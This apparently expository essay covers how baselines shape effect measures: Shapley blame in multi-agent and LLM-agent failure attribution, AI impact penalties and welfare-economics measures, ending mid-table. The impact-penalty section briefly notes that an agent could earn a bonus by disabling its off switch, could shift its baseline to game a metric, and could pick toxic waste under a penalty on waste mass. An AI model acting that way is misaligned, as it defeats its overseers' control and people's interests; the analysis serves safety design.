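To calculate an agent's Shapley share, we have to say what happens when some of the other agents are not in the group. Leaving out a price cut means the price stays the same, but a driver who doesn't speed through a junction must do something else, which we have to specify.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) considers two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction from different directions. If neither brakes, they crash. When braking, car 1 has a 20 percent chance of failing to stop and car 2 has a 60 percent chance. Mu and Najib assume that an agent outside the group does whatever makes the bad outcome least likely, which here means braking. The chance of a crash is 100 percent if neither car brakes, 60 percent if only car 2 does, 20 percent if only car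 1 does, and 12 percent if both do.

Suppose neither car braked. Mu and Najib divide the avoidable part of the risk, 1 − 0.12 = 0.88, between them. Their result is the average in this table:

| | Counted first | Counted last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Car 2 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

Car 1 bears more responsibility because braking would have helped it more. If both cars had braked and slid into each other anyway, neither would have any responsibility, since they could not have made a crash less likely.

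The shares would change if "absent" meant that the car was not at the junction at all. A crash would then need both cars, so each would get 0.5, however good its brakes were. The four axioms hold in both calculations. Choosing between them means choosing a baseline, which depends on whether we want to blame the cars for how they drove or for being there.

### Blame that rises when an agent improves

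Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, measure blame against the best result a team could have achieved and compare ways of dividing the shortfall among agents that act over many steps. Under one method, each agent's blame equals the improvement it could have made if the others had acted as before, but these amounts can add up to more than the whole shortfall. The *Banzhaf index*, which gives equal weight to every group of agents rather than to every order in which they could change, can also assign too much blame.

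The Shapley value always distributes exactly the shortfall, but it can give an agent more blame for adopting a better policy. Here is an illustration with two agents, where the numbers are the team's result:

| | Agent 2 doesn't help | Agent 2 helps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 waits for help | 0 | 10 |
| Agent 1 works alone | 1 | 4 |

Suppose agent 2 never helps. If agent 1 waits, the team falls short of the best result by 10, and the Shapley shares of the blame are 0.5 for agent 1 and 9.5 for agent 2. If agent 1 works alone, the team's result improves from 0 to 1, but agent 1's blame rises from 0.5 to 3, because working alone would hold the team back if agent 2 did help.

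The higher figure makes sense as a description of what keeps the team from its best result, but using it to penalize agent 1 would discourage the only improvement that agent can make by itself. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a method that never raises an agent's blame for such an improvement and never over-blames the team, but it leaves part of the shortfall unassigned.

### An action that works through other agents

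An agent's action may affect the outcome mainly through what other agents do next. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study this in a simulator where a clinician and an AI treat a patient with sepsis. The AI recommends a treatment in each round, and the clinician can override it. In one case where treatment failed, the researchers estimate that overriding the AI at step 10 would have given it an 82 percent chance of success.

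Triantafyllou and colleagues divide this effect into two parts. Changes in what the clinician and the AI would have done later account for 45.6 percent, and direct changes in the patient's condition account for 54.4 percent. They then use the Shapley value to divide the first part between the clinician and the AI, which attributes 26.5 percent of the whole effect to the AI's later responses. They suggest that if we don't expect the clinician to predict those responses, the clinician should bear only 73.5 percent of the blame for the decision.

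Triantafyllou and colleagues split the effect between the agents and the patient in one order. They first change what the agents do later, then add the effect on the patient given those new actions. They could equally have started with the patient and added the agents' responses afterward, which would generally give different percentages. In another of their experiments, where two actors deliver objects on a grid, measuring both effects from the original course of events gave figures that didn't add up to the total. They average over orders only when dividing the agents' part. They see no need to average over the patient's successive states, because time fixes their order.

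In a larger test, they examined 8,728 alternative actions from 600 failed treatments, keeping only actions with an estimated effect of at least 0.8. When they measured the effects through the clinician and through the AI separately, the sum differed from the combined effect by up to 95 percent. The Shapley shares always added up to the combined effect because the formula guarantees it. A more informative result was that the clinician's share fell when they made the clinician less likely to override the AI, and reached zero when the clinician always accepted the recommendation, as one would expect.

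### Finding the step where a team of language models failed

Developers face the same problem when deciding what to fix after a team of language-model agents fails dozens of steps into a task. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of such teams, describes a method that uses Shapley values to find the responsible agents and a separate causal analysis to find the critical steps.

When a run fails, many researchers use the order of its errors to decide which one to blame. They call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. A run may contain several decisive errors, so *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) both choose the earliest.

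*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses nearly the opposite of the earliest-error rule. Shah's software keeps the run unchanged up to a given step, has the model choose again at that step, and continues the run from there. It repeats this many times to measure how often the run still fails. Because the later steps are also rerun, even an irrelevant early step may seem to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a new choice still makes a detectable difference. If a run failed because of mistakes at steps 3 and 7, and avoiding either would have saved it, the earliest-error rule attributes the failure to step 3, while Shah's rule attributes it to step 7.

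For failures like this one, Shah also calculates Shapley shares. The test case was a simulated run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong, and each has a 30 percent chance of going wrong on a new attempt. Holding both steps as they originally went raises the chance of failure from 0.09 to 1, a total effect of 0.91. Each step adds 0.70 if counted last and 0.21 if counted first, so the two effects sum to 1.40 or 0.42. The exact Shapley share is 0.455 each. The software estimated 0.44 and 0.45, and about 0 for a third step that had no effect. This shows that the estimate works when the answer is known, but the test had only three steps and no real language model.

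*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people agree on the cause of a failure by having three experts independently mark the faulty steps in 289 failed runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, 56.1 percent were marked by just one expert and only 16.2 percent by all three. The experts disagreed partly because they had different ideas of what the agents should have done. For example, an expert who thinks the agents should have searched the web first will blame an early decision to write code, while one who accepts that decision will look for a later mistake.

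The experts used different baselines, and averaging over the order of steps wouldn't have settled their disagreement. Instead of choosing one answer, In and colleagues rank the steps by how many experts marked them, so that developers can start with the steps everyone considers faulty.

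## When two baselines rank the same policies in opposite orders

The experts who marked the failed runs disagreed because they compared the same events with different baselines. But people who use different baselines can report different effects and still recommend the same policy. They will always agree on the ranking if each person measures an effect as the value of the outcome minus the value of their own fixed baseline.

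Let $V(\pi)$ be the value of what happens under policy $\pi$, and $V(b)$ the value of the baseline $b$. The effect of the policy is $E_b(\pi) = V(\pi) - V(b)$, so for any two policies

$$E_b(\pi_1) - E_b(\pi_2) = V(\pi_1) - V(\pi_2).$$

The baseline cancels when one agent's effect is subtracted from another's. In Marklund and colleagues' grid, an agent that achieves 6 has an effect of +1.9 compared with the frozen world and −1.8 compared with the world without an agent. An agent that achieves 7 has effects of +2.9 and −0.8 against the same baselines. The second agent's effect is 1.0 higher with either baseline.

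The signs still differ, but "deploy no agent" comes first under both baselines once we list it as a policy. Its effect is +3.7 against the frozen world and 0 against the world without an agent. If we leave that policy out, deploying an agent looks good under one baseline and bad under the other.

The baseline no longer cancels out if we count losses differently from gains, or if the unit of measurement changes from one policy to the next. The baseline can also matter when we add up effects on several people, or when a rule forbids any policy that leaves someone below it.

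### Counting only losses

Suppose one room holds 8 vases on a shelf that is about to collapse, and a van is bringing 9 vases to a second, empty room. An AI agent can't look after both rooms properly. Under policy P it concentrates on the shelf, and under policy Q it concentrates on the delivery.

| Unbroken vases | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent acts | 8 | 0 |
| If the agent does nothing | 0 | 9 |
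| Policy P | 8 | 4 |
| Policy Q | 5 | 9 |

The next table measures each policy against both baselines, using three formulas.

| | P, compared with before | Q, compared with before | P, compared with inaction | Q, compared with inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the total | +4 | +6 | +3 | +5 |
| Losses only | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Losses plus gains, both as penalties | 4 | 12 | 13 | 5 |

If we score policies by the change in the total, Q is better by 2 with either baseline. But a designer who penalizes only losses would choose P with the starting-state baseline and Q with the inaction baseline. The ranking still reverses if the designer penalizes gains as well.

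The reversal can occur even when gains count. Suppose each vase lost counts twice as much as each vase gained. Compared with the earlier state, P scores 4 and Q scores 9 − 6 = 3. Compared with inaction, P scores 8 − 10 = −2 and Q scores 5. The two baselines disagree whenever a loss counts more than 5/3 times as much as a gain.

When only one quantity is measured, changing the baseline $b$ in a losses-only formula can create a tie but can't reverse a ranking, because the loss $\max(0, b-x)$ never rises when the outcome $x$ improves. A formula that penalizes every difference from the baseline can reverse a ranking even with one quantity. Saving a vase scores better than letting it break if the baseline is one whole vase, but worse if the baseline is none. The gridworld agents showed both kinds of conflict when the starting-state baseline led them to take the sushi and the inaction baseline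 led them to put the vase back.

Richens and colleagues' measure of harm also counts only losses, so a different default action can change which of two actions is rated more harmful. Subtracting harm from benefit, as they define them, gives the difference in expected utility between an action and the default, so the resulting ranking doesn't depend on the default.

The same reasoning explains part of the trouble with the red light. Under stepwise inaction, an agent that set off and then stopped for the pedestrian got a penalty of 10 for setting off, and stopping never reduced it. Suppose the designer had credited gains as well. Let $F_t$ be the value of what would follow if the agent did nothing after step $t$. If nothing is left to chance, the stepwise effects of $T$ actions add up to

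$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (F_t - F_{t-1}) = F_T - F_0,$$

which is exactly the effect measured against inaction from the start. Setting off would count as −10 and stopping as +10, for a total of 0. Stepwise inaction and inaction from the start therefore give different totals here because the penalty discards or reverses the sign of gains.

Designers keep gains from offsetting losses because otherwise an agent could break one person's vase and make up for it by saving someone else's. An impact penalty is meant to discourage such trades, but this design choice makes the ranking of policies depend on the baseline.

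### A yardstick that changes with the policy

The household can now have either plan A, the AI service that halves the price of good 1, or plan B, which cuts the price of good 2 to a quarter, but not both.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Household's utility | 3200 | 3600 |
| Compensating variation (CV) | 37.6 | 30.0 |
| Equivalent variation (EV) | 53.1 | 60.0 |

The household prefers plan B, and the EV also ranks it first. The CV ranks plan A first, even though there is only one person, the status quo is the same for both plans, and both measures count gains and losses.

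The EV ranks the plans correctly because it is *money-metric utility* minus a fixed baseline. Money-metric utility measures a person's well-being as the money needed to reach it at fixed reference prices. Border (2020), in *Topics in Demand Theory*, writes it as $e(p^*, u)$, where $p^*$ can be any list of prices. More well-being always costs more at given prices, so for one person every choice of $p^*$ produces the same ranking. The EV keeps $p^*$ at the old prices for every plan, whereas the CV changes it from one plan to the next.

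Income is $m$ under every plan, so the CV of plan $k$ is $m - e(p_k, u_0)$. This formula uses the household's old level of well-being, $u_0$, and not the level the plan would produce, so it ranks plans by how cheap they make the old standard of living. That standard costs 62.4 under plan A and 70 under plan B. Much of the cost is for the 40 necessary units of good 1, which only plan A makes cheaper.

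We can also see the error by imagining that the household pays the CV. It would then have only 62.4 or 70 left, and at any income below 88.3 it would prefer plan A, because a household that poor would rather have cheap necessities. But it won't actually pay, and with its full income of 100 it prefers plan B.

The CV gets the answer right if we compare the plans directly. Starting from plan A, the CV of switching to plan B is

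$$e(p_B, 3600) - e(p_B, 3200) = 100 - 96.6 = 3.4.$$

Moving from plan A to plan B has a compensating variation (CV) of 3.4. The positive sign is correct, as it always is for one person making a single move, because the CV values both levels of well-being at the same prices. Moving from the status quo has a CV of 37.6 for plan A and 30.0 for plan B. So an economist who compares each plan with the status quo recommends plan A, while one who compares the plans with each other recommends plan B. Border warns that CVs generally don't add up along a chain of changes. Here, going from the status quo to plan A and then to plan B gives 37.6 + 3.4 = 41.0, rather than the 30.0 for going straight to plan B.

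John Chipman and James Moore worked out in 1980 when the CV ranks several options correctly against one status quo. The answer depends on what can differ between the options:

- If income is the same in every option, preferences must be *homothetic*, meaning that a richer person buys the same goods in the same proportions, only more of them.
- If the price of one good is the same in every option, preferences must be quasilinear in that good, so that any extra income goes on it and nothing else.
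- If all prices and income can vary freely, no preferences are enough.

With homothetic preferences, we can label well-being so that $e(p,u) = u\,g(p)$, where $g$ depends only on prices. Then the CV is $m - u_0\,g(p_k)$ and the household's new well-being is $m/g(p_k)$. Both rise when $g(p_k)$ falls, so they rank the plans the same way. If our household had no necessary units to buy and its utility were $x_1x_2$, its CV would be 29.3 for plan A and 50.0 for plan B, and its EV would be 41.4 and 100, so plan B would rank first on both measures.

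With quasilinear preferences, the CV equals $u_k - u_0$, which is again a value minus a fixed baseline.

No preferences suffice when everything can vary. If an option improves on the status quo, doubling all its prices and the household's income also doubles the CV. The CV therefore ranks the original and doubled options differently, even though the household can buy exactly the same things under both.

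These conditions are strict. People spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer, so their preferences aren't homothetic, and Lozada's objections to quasilinear preferences apply here too. An economist ranking more than two options for one household can avoid the problem by using the EV.

### Could the winners compensate the losers?

The EV's advantage doesn't extend to groups. Most policies make some people better off and others worse off, and economists in the 1930s wanted to judge such policies without comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. Nicholas Kaldor and Hicks proposed a test in 1939. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* illustrates it with Kaldor's example of the repeal of the English Corn Laws, which hurt landowners and helped people who bought bread. Repeal passes the test if the gainers could have compensated the landowners in full and still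 been better off, whether or not they actually pay. Kaldor thought that whether to pay was a political question on which economists had no special authority.

Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change and its reversal can both pass this test. Feldman explains the argument with a diagram. In a simple numerical example, Ann gets 2 units of utility from each loaf of bread and 1 from each piece of cloth, while Ben gets 1 from each loaf and 2 from each piece of cloth. Situation X has 10 loaves and 4 pieces of cloth in total, and situation Y has 4 loaves and 10 pieces of cloth.

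| | Ann has | Ben has | Ann's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation X | 4 bread | 6 bread, 4 cloth | 8 | 14 |
| Situation Y | 4 bread, 6 cloth | 4 cloth | 14 | 8 |
| Y, after Ann gives Ben 4 cloth | 4 bread, 2 cloth | 8 cloth | 10 | 16 |
| X, after Ben gives Ann 4 bread | 8 bread | 2 bread, 4 cloth | 16 | 10 |

Moving from X to Y helps Ann and hurts Ben. If she then gave him 4 pieces of cloth, both would be better off than in X, so the move passes. Moving back to X helps Ben and hurts Ann. If he then gave her 4 loaves, both would be better off than in Y, so the return also passes.

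The result depends on who was well off to begin with. In X, Ben has most of the utility, and Y's large stock of cloth is ideal for preserving that distribution. In Y, Ann has most of the utility, and X's large stock of bread is better for preserving that one. Baqaee and Burstein's $A$, which measures how much of every good we could throw away while keeping everyone at least as well off as in the status quo, is also above 1 in both directions, at 1.2. Each situation therefore looks about 20 percent better than the other when the other is the status quo.

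Scitovsky's remedy was to require that a change pass the test and that its reversal fail. Neither move in the example meets this requirement, so the stricter test gives no recommendation. Feldman points out a further weakness, which is that the result can change when the same goods are distributed differently. In the third row of the table, Ann has already given Ben the cloth. Moving from X to that row passes the stricter test, but moving from X to Y does not, although the total goods in Y are the same.

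Paul Samuelson concluded in 1950 that economists should compare all the distributions of well-being each situation makes possible. One situation is better than another only if, for every distribution the second allows, the first offers one that is better for everybody. This rules out reversals but leaves many pairs unranked. X and Y in the example are unranked because X is better if we want Ann to have most of the utility and Y is better if we want Ben to have it.

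Applying any of these tests requires knowing people's preferences. Chambers and Echenique (2025) ask in *Empirical welfare economics* what an economist can conclude from a limited record of what each person bought at which prices. If someone bought one basket when they could have afforded another, the economist can infer that they like the first at least as much. These inferences usually leave many baskets unranked, so we may be unable to tell from the data whether compensation is possible, even before considering reversals.

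### Adding up sums of money

Economists often add up everyone's CV or EV instead of working out which transfers of goods are possible. Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that the total can be positive when there is nothing to gain, so a positive total doesn't necessarily mean that the winners gain more than the losers lose.

In an *exchange economy*, people divide a fixed stock of goods and produce nothing. An allocation is *efficient* if no exchange could make one person better off without making another worse off. Under standard assumptions, every efficient allocation has a list of prices at which each person's basket is the cheapest way to reach their level of well-being. Person $i$ has the basket $x_i$ in one efficient allocation, with prices $p$, and the basket $y_i$ in another, with prices $q$.

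At prices $p$, the basket $x_i$ is the cheapest way to reach its level of well-being. The basket $y_i$ is one way to reach its own level, but there may be a cheaper one. The EV of the move for person $i$ is therefore at most $p \cdot y_i - p \cdot x_i$, the difference in what the two baskets cost. Adding over everyone gives

$$\sum_i EV_i \;\leq\; p \cdot \Big(\sum_i y_i - \sum_i x_i\Big) = 0,$$

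because the total stock of goods is the same in both allocations. At prices $q$ the roles are reversed. Now $y_i$ is the cheapest way to reach its level and $x_i$ may not be, so

$$\sum_i CV_i \;\geq\; q \cdot \Big(\sum_i y_i - \sum_i x_i\Big) = 0.$$

For a move between two efficient allocations, the summed EV is never positive and the summed CV is never negative. This result, known as *Boadway's paradox*, holds for a move in either direction, however much it redistributes between people.

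Ann and Ben can illustrate this too. Suppose there are always 10 loaves and 10 pieces of cloth. At first, Ann has all the bread and 4 pieces of cloth, and Ben has the other 6 pieces. A loaf costs 2 and a piece of cloth costs 1. Later, Ann has 6 loaves and no cloth, and Ben has everything else. A loaf now costs 1 and a piece of cloth costs 2. Ann's utility has fallen from 24 to 12, and Ben's has risen from 12 to 24.

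| | Ann | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV of the move | −6 | +12 | +6 |
| CV of moving back | +12 | −6 | +6 |
| EV of the move | −12 | +6 | −6 |
| EV of moving back | +6 | −12 | −6 |

An economist who relies on the summed CV would approve the move and then its reversal, recording a gain of 6 each time, while one who relies on the summed EV would always keep things as they are.

Ben could not pay Ann the 6 she needs and still have the gain of 6 shown in the first row. The original allocation was efficient, so no division of the same goods can leave both of them better off than before. The calculation wrongly assumes that prices would stay at their new level while Ben paid. If he gave up that much, the two of them would want different goods, and prices would move. Johansson and Kriström (2021) treat the paradox as a flaw in the CV and EV, since a redistribution has no effect on efficiency.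 They use the idea of a compensated equilibrium to describe a case in which the paradox disappears.

The CV of a move is minus the EV of the return, so a conflict between the two sums is also a reversal. If the summed CV favors a move and the summed EV opposes it, the summed CV also favors going back. *Non-monetary Valuation and the Perils of Potential Pareto* (Lozada, 2022) shows that the same conflicts appear without prices or money, in a model where people value apples in terms of bananas. In one case, applying the CV test twice supports taking everything from one person, while applying the EV test twice supports taking almost everything from the other.

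Summing CVs is in one respect worse than Kaldor and Hicks's original compensation test. Applied to actual goods, that test would approve neither of Ann and Ben's two moves, because the stock of goods is the same and both allocations are efficient. Blackorby and Donaldson (1990), in *The Case against the Use of the Sum of Compensating Variations*, show that the sum's ranking can reverse even when the compensation test's doesn't. If governments can transfer money freely between people, the winners can compensate the losers only if the sum is positive, but a positive sum doesn't guarantee that they can. According to Feldman, Blackorby and Donaldson's results make Boadway's inconsistency normal whenever relative prices change and people respond by buying different goods.

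Feldman lists four exceptions where adding up money is consistent: there is only one good, relative prices stay the same, nobody switches between goods when prices change, or everyone has the same homothetic preferences. In an exchange economy, each of these turns the inequalities in the proof into equalities, so both sums are zero.

The paradox matters less when prices barely change. If people's purchases respond smoothly to prices, the false gain grows roughly with the square of the price change, so halving the price change cuts it to about a quarter. If a policy creates a large real gain and moves prices by 1 or 2 percent, the measured gain will probably have the right sign. The risk of error is greatest for a policy that mostly moves income between groups, because the entire measured gain may be false.

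### Whose gains the reference prices favor

The reversals in the previous example occur because prices change with the policy, so an obvious remedy is to hold prices constant. Chambers and Hayashi (2008), in *Money metric utilitarianism*, argue that money can measure social welfare meaningfully only if prices are set independently of the outcomes being compared, and they derive such a measure from axioms. For each outcome, it adds up everyone's money-metric utility at the chosen reference prices. The resulting ranking has no cycles and doesn't depend on the starting point.

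The ranking of the policies depends on the reference prices. Suppose one person cares only about good 1 and another only about good 2. Under one policy, the first person gets 10 units of good 1 and the second gets 4 units of good 2. Under another policy, the first gets 6 units of good 1 and the second gets 9 units of good 2.

| Reference prices | 10 and 4 | 6 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both goods cost 1 | 14 | 15 |
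| Good 1 costs 2, good 2 costs 1 | 24 | 21 |

The second policy ranks higher at the first set of prices and lower at the second. The ranking switches when good 1 costs 1.25 times as much as good 2. The reference prices don't change how either person ranks the policies, because the first person always prefers 10 units to 6 and the second always prefers 9 to 4. But a higher price for good 1 gives more weight to the person who wants it. Chambers and Hayashi report economist David Donaldson's warning that a high reference price for luxury goods gives more importance to the wealthy.

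The choice of unit can matter as much as the prices. Lozada cites Kjell Arne Brekke's argument that measuring in money favors people who value money least. Suppose a project is worth $100 to a rich person and costs a poor person the equivalent of $60. The rich person would pay $50 for an extra hour of free time, and the poor person would pay only $10. Measured in dollars, the project has a net benefit of $40. Measured in hours of free time, the rich person gains 2 and the poor person loses 6, so the same preferences give a net loss of 4 hours.

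The same difficulty arises in measuring national income, because statisticians must value this year's goods at either the old prices or the new ones. The economist Arthur Pigou conjectured that if the same people kept the same preferences and the same shares of total income, a rise in real income at either set of prices would show a real improvement. *Real National Income with Homothetic Preferences and a Fixed Distribution of Income* (Moore and Chipman, 1980) examines this claim for people with homothetic preferences. Moore and Chipman also count a change as an improvement if the gainers could compensate the losers. A new technology that changes people's shares of income would violate Pigou's condition.

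### A baseline that decides who has lost

Even when people agree on a total and the baseline cancels out of it, the baseline may still affect how policies rank through a rule about individuals. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study an AI model that chooses between two options on each question, where its choices affect many people with different preferences. The baseline is a model that tosses a coin.

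Let $v_{nz}$ be how much better person $n$ finds the first option in question $z$, with a negative number if they prefer the second. Let $P(z)$ be the probability that the model chooses the first option. The person's welfare is then

$$U_n = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[v_{nz}\big(P(z) - \tfrac12\big)\Big],$$

where the average is over the questions the model will face. The $\tfrac12$ is the coin toss. Multiplied out, it contributes an amount that doesn't depend on the model, so it cancels when we compare two models by the sum of everyone's welfare, with or without weights.

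Wojtowicz and colleagues then add a floor, so that the best model is the one with the highest total among those that keep every person's welfare at or above some level $b_n$. They suggest three floors:

- Zero, so that nobody does worse than under a coin toss.
- The person's welfare under a *random dictatorship*, which picks a person at random and decides as that person would.
- A small negative number, so that each person can lose at most a set fraction of the most they could possibly gain.

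A floor of zero makes the coin toss matter. Suppose there is only one question, and the first person prefers the first option by 3 while the second person prefers the second option by 1. The table gives each person's gain or loss, with the first person's figure first.

| Baseline | Always choose the first option | Toss a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | +1.5 and −0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| Always the first option | 0 and 0 | −1.5 and +0.5 |

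Always choosing the first option gives a total that is higher by 1, whichever baseline we use. But if nobody may fall below the baseline, a coin-toss baseline rules out always choosing the first option, and the other baseline rules out tossing a coin. In each case only the baseline itself passes, because on a single question one person can gain only if the other loses.

Compromise is easier with more questions. If a second question reverses the two people's stakes, the model can decide each question in favor of the person who cares more about it. Compared with tossing a coin twice, each person gains 1.5 on one question and loses 0.5 on the other, for a net gain of 1.

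Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the best model under a floor is also the best model under a weighted total, with extra weight for the people the floor protects. If person $n$ has weight $w_n$, the new weight is $w_n + \eta_n$, and $\eta_n$ is zero for anyone whose floor doesn't constrain the model. Choosing a baseline for the floor therefore also affects whose preferences the model follows more closely.

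They also consider a softer rule, in which people accept a personal loss if it produces enough benefit for everyone. With a degree of public spirit $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the rule requires

$$(1-\gamma) \times \text{own loss} \;\leq\; \gamma \times \text{social gain},$$

where both sides compare the model with a reference model. They give the status quo and the coin toss as possible references. At $\gamma = 0$ this is the strict rule that nobody may lose. At $\gamma = 1$ it requires only that total welfare not fall, which the model with the highest total always satisfies, so the reference no longer affects the choice. The baseline matters most when people are least willing to accept a loss for the common good.

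To see how these rules would work in practice, Wojtowicz and colleagues used a collection of more than 200,000 choices between pairs of chatbot replies, made by over 3,000 people in five countries. They kept the 2,387 annotators who gave at least 20 answers and estimated each one's preferences over 15 features of a reply. They calculated every annotator's welfare under several ways of combining those preferences.

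The three methods without a floor (maximizing total welfare, random dictatorship, and the usual training on everyone's pooled ratings) each left some annotators worse off than a coin toss would have. With a floor, nobody fell below the chosen level, but average welfare was lower, and it fell further as the floor rose toward zero. Most of this loss came from a few annotators whose preferences differed so much from the others' that keeping them above the floor pulled the model away from what suited everyone else.

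These results come from estimated preferences rather than people using the resulting models. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that a weighted sum of the 15 features captures what each person wants, and they compare floors using a setting in which choices involve almost no randomness.

The coin toss is also more a convenient baseline than a natural one. It treats the two options evenly and requires no data about an earlier system, but a company that updates a chatbot is replacing a working model. An annotator could be happier with the new model than with a coin toss, but happier still with the old model. With the old model as the reference, that annotator might need the floor's protection, while someone both models serve badly might not.

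## Conditions a baseline should meet, and which of them conflict

A coin toss and the previous model are both defensible references for a new chatbot, and more examples won't settle which to use. We can instead list the conditions a measure of effects should meet, then check which baselines meet them. Economists call such conditions axioms, price statisticians call them tests, and AI researchers have drawn up similar lists for impact penalties.

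Let $E(a,b)$ be the measured effect when $a$ is the baseline and $b$ is the outcome, with a positive number for an improvement. Five conditions concern the arithmetic:

1. *No effect for no change:* $E(a,a)=0$. Otherwise the measure reports an effect when nothing has happened.
2. *Agreement with unanimous preference:* if everyone prefers $b$ to $a$, then $E(a,b)>0$. Otherwise the measure can count against a change that nobody opposes.
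3. *Consistent ranking:* $E(a,b)>E(a,c)$ exactly when $E(c,b)>0$. Comparing two policies with the status quo should give the same order as comparing them with each other.
4. *Reversal:* $E(b,a)=-E(a,b)$. Going back cancels going forward, so nobody can build up a gain by making a change and undoing it over and over.
5. *Additivity:* $E(a,b)+E(b,c)=E(a,c)$. The total should not depend on how many stages we divide a change into.

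Another five matter when the measured party can respond to the measure:

6. *No reward for interference:* an agent with no task should do at least as well by leaving the default course of events alone as by altering it. Otherwise it has a reason to stop changes it didn't cause.
7. *Delayed effects counted:* harm that arrives later should count. Otherwise a dropped vase is free as long as it takes a while to land.
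8. *Computable from the present state:* the measure should not need a record of how the world got here. Krakovna, in the post she published as Vika, calls this the Markov property, and standard learning methods rely on it.
9. *Time-consistency:* the agent's preferences about its later choices should be the same now as when it makes them. Otherwise it may pay to restrict itself.
10. *No control over the baseline:* the measured party should not be able to choose the baseline or shift it. Otherwise it can improve its figure without improving the outcome.

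### Additivity requires a judgment of states

Suppose $E$ satisfies additivity for all states. Pick any state $o$ and define $V(a)=E(o,a)$. Applying additivity to $o$, $a$ and $b$ gives $E(o,a)+E(a,b)=E(o,b)$, and therefore

$$E(a,b)=V(b)-V(a).$$

Every additive measure is a difference between the values of two states. Every such difference is also additive, because $V(b)$ cancels when we add $V(b)-V(a)$ to $V(c)-V(b)$. Picking a different state $o$ only adds a constant to $V$.

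This formula guarantees no effect for no change, consistent ranking and reversal, but not agreement with unanimous preference, because $V$ could be the number of paper clips in the world.

The other conditions are weaker than additivity. Suppose a state is a single number and $E(a,b)=(b-a)^3$. This measure satisfies reversal and consistent ranking, but it isn't additive, because going from 0 to 1 and then to 2 counts as 2, while going straight from 0 to 2 counts as 8.

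The proof also assumes that the effect depends only on the two end states. Consumer surplus depends on the path prices take between them, so it cannot be derived from a value function $V$.

The theorem is awkward for impact penalties, which are never negative. If a penalty $D$ is additive, then $D(a,b)+D(b,a)=D(a,a)=0$. Two numbers that can't be negative add up to zero only if both are zero, so the only additive penalty of this kind is no penalty at all. Relative reachability and attainable utility satisfy a weaker condition, the triangle inequality:

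$$D(a,c)\leq D(a,b)+D(b,c).$$

If we measure each stage of a change from the one before, more stages can raise the total but never lower it.

We could make attainable utility additive by letting gains offset losses. The value function would then be the agent's average ability to pursue a range of goals, and the agent would earn a bonus for becoming more powerful, including by disabling its off switch. To avoid this, the designer would have to say which gains are good.

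Impact penalties are meant to limit the damage when designers have failed to specify what people value. A penalty that relies on the same faulty specification could fail in the same situations as the task reward.

Measuring impact may require some judgment of value. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* describes an AI that runs a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. It can choose among reactions, some of which produce harmless oxygen and others toxic waste. The AI picks whichever gives the most product for the least waste, even if the waste is mostly toxic. A heavier penalty might make the AI shut down the plant but wouldn't make it prefer oxygen. The same penalty would discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost, because that is also a change. The paper suggests weighting changes by how much people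 care about them, but says that how to specify those weights is an open problem.

Additivity also conflicts with the condition on interference. Suppose an agent has no task and its only reward is the additive effect $V(s_T)-V(s'_T)$, where $s_T$ is the final state and $s'_T$ is the final state under inaction. The agent can't change $s'_T$, so it makes $V(s_T)$ as high as possible. An additive measure therefore rewards interference unless the default already has the highest $V$ the agent could achieve. If we trusted $V$, we might welcome the interference, since an agent that rescues a vase also departs from the default.

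### Conditions that single out Hicks's measures

For one person, the compensating variation (CV) and equivalent variation (EV) both have the right sign, whereas consumer surplus can have the wrong one (Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark, 2008, *Hicksian Surplus Measures of Individual Welfare Change*). The CV and EV differ in which other conditions they satisfy, and Udo Ebert worked out which conditions determine each measure. He put Hicks's measures on an axiomatic basis in *Axiomatic foundations of Hicksian measures of welfare change* (1987), and derived the EV, the CV and a measure based on money-metric utility from elementary properties in *Consumer's Surplus* (1995).

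Two simple conditions, which are an illustration rather than Ebert's own list, show how this can work for the EV:

- If prices stay at their old level and only income changes, the effect is the change in income.
- Two outcomes that the person finds equally good count as the same effect.

For any new prices and income, there is an income that would be equally good at the old prices. The second condition implies that both outcomes have the same effect. The first implies that this effect is that income minus the original income, which is the equivalent variation (EV). We get the compensating variation (CV) if we instead hold prices at their new level and treat equally good starting points alike.

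No measure can satisfy all of these conditions for the household in plan A. If equally good starting points count alike, and so do equally good outcomes, the effect can depend only on the two levels of well-being. But raising the household's utility from 900 to 3200 takes 53.1 in extra income at the old prices and 37.6 at the new ones, so if income also counts at face value, the same effect would have to equal both amounts. Money-metric utility avoids this conflict by counting income at face value only at the reference prices.

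One compromise is to average the CV and the EV. The average satisfies reversal because the CV of a move is the negative of the EV of the reverse move.

| | CV | EV | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo to plan A | 37.6 | 53.1 | 45.4 |
| Status quo to plan B | 30.0 | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Plan A to plan B | 3.4 | 4.9 | 4.1 |

But the average ranks plan A slightly above plan B when we start from the status quo, and then counts switching from plan A to plan B as a gain. It fails consistent ranking, and additivity too, since 45.4 + 4.1 is not 45.0. For one person, the measures compare as follows:

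| | No change, no effect | Right sign | Consistent ranking | Reversal | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
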